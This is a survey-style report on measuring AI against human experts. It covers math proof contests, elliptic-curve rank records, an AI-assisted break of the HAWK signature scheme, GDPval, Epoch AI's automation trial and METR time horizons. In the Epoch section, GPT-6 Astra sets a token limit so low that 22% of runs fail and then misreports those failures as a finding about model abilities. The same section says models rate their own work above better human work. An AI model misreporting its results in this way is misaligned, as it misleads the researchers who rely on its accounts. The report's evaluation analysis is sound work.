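|---|---|---|
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
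| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Equations with random noise | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

These four problems suggest that the time an expert needs to solve a problem is a poor predictor of whether a model will solve it. But four problems are too few to establish a pattern, and the times are the authors' own estimates.

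No mathematician took the June test, although press coverage treated the results as a defeat for AI. Husain (2026), in *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*, wrote that no model matched a top mathematician. The ten problems came from ten different areas, and hardly anyone could solve even five of them in a day. The organizers had also made the test harder by trying candidate problems on several models beforehand, and those models solved none of the ten chosen.

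In October, referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The negative scores were meant to discourage wrong answers. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

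MerLean got only four right even though it was partly built on GPT-6 Astra, which got seven right alone. A harness can evidently worsen a model's results as well as improve them. Citations improved, but First Proof (2026) judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

The problems and scoring changed between June and October, so the difference in scores is only a rough measure of progress. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have no official score yet because the next round is in January 2027.

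By October, the best system was close to the experts who set the problems, at least on proofs of up to 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems in different fields for $36. A typical specialist almost certainly couldn't do that, though nobody has tested it.

### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. A line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 1.29, which gives two more solutions, y = 0.383 and y = −0.383. Repeating this kind of construction produces infinitely many solutions in fractions. All of this curve's solutions in fractions come from the first one, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting solutions, and so on.

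From August to November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The previous increase, from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024, took people 18 years. A program can check such a record by confirming that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent, which makes the problem easy to use in tests. The research group Epoch AI includes it in a collection of open problems with automatic checkers.

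AI has beaten the best experts at setting records here, using searches that extended a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It has not yet surpassed them at explaining those records. The main question, whether ranks have any upper limit, remains open, and finding more curves can't prove that there is no limit, however high the record goes.

### Breaking a signature scheme

HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers had proposed it as a US standard that could withstand attacks by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. This strength is measured in bits, and halving it from 128 to 64, for example, would reduce an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a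 factor of about 18 billion billion.

The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). The researcher seems to have pushed the model toward harder targets. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from what appears to be this work: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack became public, as PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026. Their withdrawal is good evidence that the attack works, since they had the most reason to look for a flaw in the attack. The case also shows that AI's success against experts isn't limited to pure mathematics. But HAWK was not yet in use, and its two years of review were a much weaker test than the 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis had stood.

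### Why announced successes give no success rate

Announcements usually give the number of problems solved but not the number attempted, so readers can't calculate the success rate. In August 2026, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each result cost less than $2,000, but Willison noted that the company didn't say how often it had spent that much and failed. Ten results would be a success rate of 83% if it tried 12 problems, but only 1% if it tried 1,000. At up to $2,000 each, 1,000 attempts would have cost no more than $2 million.

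The announcements show that AI can solve at least some such problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls earlier results of this kind an "existence proof". But a mathematician can't tell from the announcements how likely a model is to solve the next problem.

OpenAI gave more information with its October release, which covered 372 (about 9%) of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company says it fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the 4,000. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The rates may differ simply because the problems were different, so it is important to know which problems were included.

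*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models the same 68 open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a spending limit for each attempt, and reported every failure. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the result didn't count because the attempt had gone over the spending limit.

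The same model scored 70% on First Proof in October, at less than $4 per problem. Its failed attempts on the Erdős conjectures cost between $545 and $572 each. The biggest difference between the two sets of problems is probably that someone had already solved the First Proof problems in 12 pages or fewer, while nobody knew whether the Erdős conjectures had a short solution.

A useful record would start with a list of problems fixed before testing and include every attempt, with its cost and any help from people. Someone also has to check that the problems are still unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

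It would also help to know how hard people had tried to solve each problem. A conjecture that three people once considered for an afternoon is very different from the Riemann hypothesis, though both count as one open problem. Mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts, so even if we had a complete record of a model's attempts, we would have no human success rate to compare it with.

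## Comparison with experts in work that needs judgement

Most professional work has no single correct answer. Two experienced lawyers can write different contracts for the same deal, and both can be good. A test of such work has to rely on people's opinions of the result, and the outcome depends on what they are asked to decide.

In a blind comparison, a professional picks the better of two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person, without knowing which is which. Graders can instead use a rubric, which lists requirements, and count how many the work meets. An expert can also decide whether the work is usable as it stands. The same report can do well by one method and badly by another. A report that meets nine of ten requirements may beat a colleague's rushed version but still be unusable if the requirement it misses is that the figures be correct.

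### Blind comparison in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the best-known blind comparison, *GDPval*, at OpenAI. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP and chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total pay in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a document or a set of slides. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and the longest take several weeks.

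Other professionals from the same occupation compared the models' work with the expert's on 220 of these tasks. Each model produced three answers per task, and three people graded each answer, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly a working year of one person's time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the expert's or better. This sounds like near-parity, but ties count in the model's favor. If a model and an expert were equally good, and graders called a tie with probability t, the model's score would be:

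t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

With 10% ties, parity is therefore 55%, not 50%. The tested models all date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's models had been improving steadily on the test, so 47.6% is best treated as a minimum for frontier models in December 2026.

A model can save time well before it reaches parity. Suppose an expert needs T hours for a task, checking the model's version takes r hours, and that version is good enough with probability w. If the expert redoes the work whenever it isn't, the expected time is:

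r + (1 − w) × T

With seven hours of work, one hour of checking and a 47.6% chance of success, this comes to about 4.7 hours.

Graders often disagreed about which piece of work was better. Two of them made the same choice only 71% of the time. Suppose each grader independently recognizes the better work with probability a, and ignore ties. Then:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a value of about 82% for *a*, so a model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. Such disagreement makes weak models look better than they are, and it would make a model that had clearly surpassed the experts look worse than it is.

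The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders who recognized a model's style could have favored it or marked it down. But a competitor's model came first in OpenAI's own test, which is some evidence against a bias toward the company's products.

A more serious objection is that GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs to know, while a professional often has to find out what a client wants before starting. The tasks also leave out work that depends on conversations, specialized company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval therefore measures how well a model carries out a clearly described assignment, which is only part of most of the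 jobs it covers.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, because many ordinary tasks don't justify their price. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. This is a sensible way to follow the most valuable uses of AI, but it is a weaker guide to typical office work.

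### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI used a stricter standard. It asked whether models could do its staff's regular tasks well enough that it would accept the same work from an employee. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

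*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in October 2026. Its follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covers the November round, in which GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the verdict depends, as in other tests, on which humans the models are compared with.

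The choice of tasks also affects how models rank. Fable 5.2 was far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in Epoch's results, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Kan and colleagues' November ranking.

Epoch's result that no model met the standard on any task is partly due to how it maintains the test. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models master them, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail. The same result could hold for years while models took over more of Epoch's work.

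A model that scores 65% may have met the easier requirements and missed the difficult ones, so the score also doesn't mean that it has done 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues observed that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code may have run without errors, so a program that only checked for errors could have missed the problem, but a researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

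After seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still produced a graph cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings in their results. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

A reader's comment on the October report cites an even wider gap. In the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, GPT-5 completed 1.7% and the best agent 2.5%. Just under half of the failed projects fell below a professional standard, and over a third had incomplete or faulty files. GPT-5 was also tested in GDPval, where the leading models came close to the experts. The projects were different, but part of the contrast probably comes from the grading, since Remote Labor Index graders judged whether a client would accept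 the work, while GDPval graders chose the better of two versions.

### How METR turns success rates into hours

METR originally avoided the problem of opinions by using only tasks that a program can score. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated METR's time horizons as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest takes a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a script, and one of the longer ones takes eight hours, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies.
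2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. A task's length is the average time of those who succeeded (a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very slow attempts).
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt.
4. The researchers fitted a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

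The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a horizon of around 17 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%, according to the forum survey from July, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives a 14% chance of success on a task that takes 170 hours, or about a month of work. At 99% success, the horizon is about three minutes, close to the survey's four minutes.

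Both extremes are less certain than the middle of the curve. Kwa and colleagues say they have too few tasks to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success, so the four-minute figure for Mythos depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

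The human times have weaknesses too. When METR says a task takes a person eight hours, it counts only people who finish it, and on the two sets of longer tasks only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. A model with a 50% success rate may therefore be closer to the professionals than it sounds.

Few people have the time to attempt the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with 228 tasks, includes 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were hard enough to challenge the model.

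Estimates of the growth rate depend on the tasks and the starting year. The table shows how many days the time horizon took to double.

| Period | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure combines revised estimates for newer models with original estimates for the oldest. Growth is faster when measured from a later starting year, which suggests that progress has sped up. But changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

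### METR's November 2026 update

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported in 2025.

The update added much longer tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty that Cotra described, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This account summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, so it may be blunter than METR's own verdict. In another task, models scored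 philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are unusually relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research, because choosing what to measure is a large part of that research. METR had already used two related tests in its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). One tests reasoning about conceptual arguments, and the other requires open-ended research and a written report.

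The staff's judgement is a demanding standard, much like Epoch's. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they may call a design useful only if it offers something they hadn't thought of. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

A low score in November also doesn't show that progress on judgement is slow. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness" using 16 features, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved about as quickly on both. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so it's unclear whether this also holds for philosophy or research design.

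### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often AI agents complete work that the company's researchers give them. In October 2026, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

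These numbers are well below what METR's results might suggest. By July, Claude Mythos was succeeding half the time on 17-hour tasks, but in October OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data contradicts influential forecasts. Naam calculates that METR-style estimates of the time horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

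The horizons in those ratios are Naam's conversions of scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability, not METR's own measurements. The conversion adds further uncertainty. The gap between 17 hours and two to four hours is smaller, and differences in context could explain it.

Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of context on a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a three-hour task might take a skilled outsider between 15 and 54 hours, a range that includes a 17-hour horizon. This is a rough comparison between different models and companies, but it shows that the two results don't have to conflict.

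The choice of tasks could also raise or lower OpenAI's figure. Researchers who have learned what agents are good at will give them tasks they are likely to complete. As the agents improve, researchers may give them more difficult work, and the success rate would understate their progress.

### Whether automatic checking explains the gap

A common explanation for these results is that reinforcement learning depends on scoring many attempts, which is easy only where a program can do it. In programming, automatic tests can often score an attempt in seconds. Grading a million attempts at GDPval's pace of an hour per comparison would take about 500 working years, and graders would often disagree.

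Developers could use a model as the grader instead. OpenAI trained one for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But at Epoch, models rated their own output above better human work, so training a model on such ratings would reward it for what it already does.

The explanation is plausible and fits the broad pattern. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But coding tasks usually have other advantages too, such as clear instructions and all the necessary files, so the pattern alone can't show that models do better on them because the results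 can be checked.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tried to separate some of these factors. GPT-5.4 rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model can easily check its score while working. The paper then examined whether four models did better or worse on each task than its length predicted. Easy checking made no clear difference. The only feature with a statistically significant effect in the expected direction was whether familiar methods were enough to solve the task, and that result was borderline.

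This counts only slightly against the explanation. Every task in the analysis had automatic scoring, so there was no comparison between tasks that a program can score and tasks that only people can. A model's ability to check its work during an attempt is also different from its developer's ability to reward similar work in training. The analysis did include ratings of how closely each task resembled typical training tasks, but a model produced those ratings and they may be inaccurate.

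OpenAI's figures fit the explanation less well. The agents succeeded far less often at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs. If checkability were the main factor, they should have done better at the code, because a program can test whether it runs and how fast, while monitoring often requires someone to decide whether an odd result matters. Writing the code may simply have been harder. Kan and colleagues similarly describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, though it led their overall ranking.

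Missing context accounts for the drop in GDPval results when models knew less about the assignment, and it may account for most of the difference between METR's horizons and OpenAI's. It could also have hurt the evaluations that models designed for METR, whose staff know which questions they still need to answer. But it probably doesn't explain the poor scores on philosophical arguments, which usually contain most of what a reader needs to judge them.

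The graders' preferences matter too, though probably less. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its files as images, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instructions also removed stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. Graders had evidently been marking the model down partly for its formatting. But some faults don't depend on a grader's tastes, such as black squares in a document or an experiment whose supposed discovery is only an effect of its own token limit.

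For philosophical arguments, preferences are harder to rule out. If the reference scores came from people, a model could lose points for disagreeing with them even if it reasoned well. High agreement between independent experts would make this less likely.

Models can do well on work that humans grade, as GPT-6 Astra did in First Proof, where expert referees judged the proofs. But mathematics has clear standards of correctness, and developers can reward correct answers in training even if a person has to read the final proof.

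The most direct test would be to train models on work that needs judgement and see whether the gap closes. Developers seem to be moving in that direction. The Transcript Desk's interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* covers how reinforcement learning is spreading from mathematics and coding competitions to messier real-world work. If the main obstacle is a lack of reliable rewards, models trained this way should get better at designing evaluations and judging arguments, even without extra context. Giving current models the files, conversations and history that an employee has should help more if the main obstacle is missing context.
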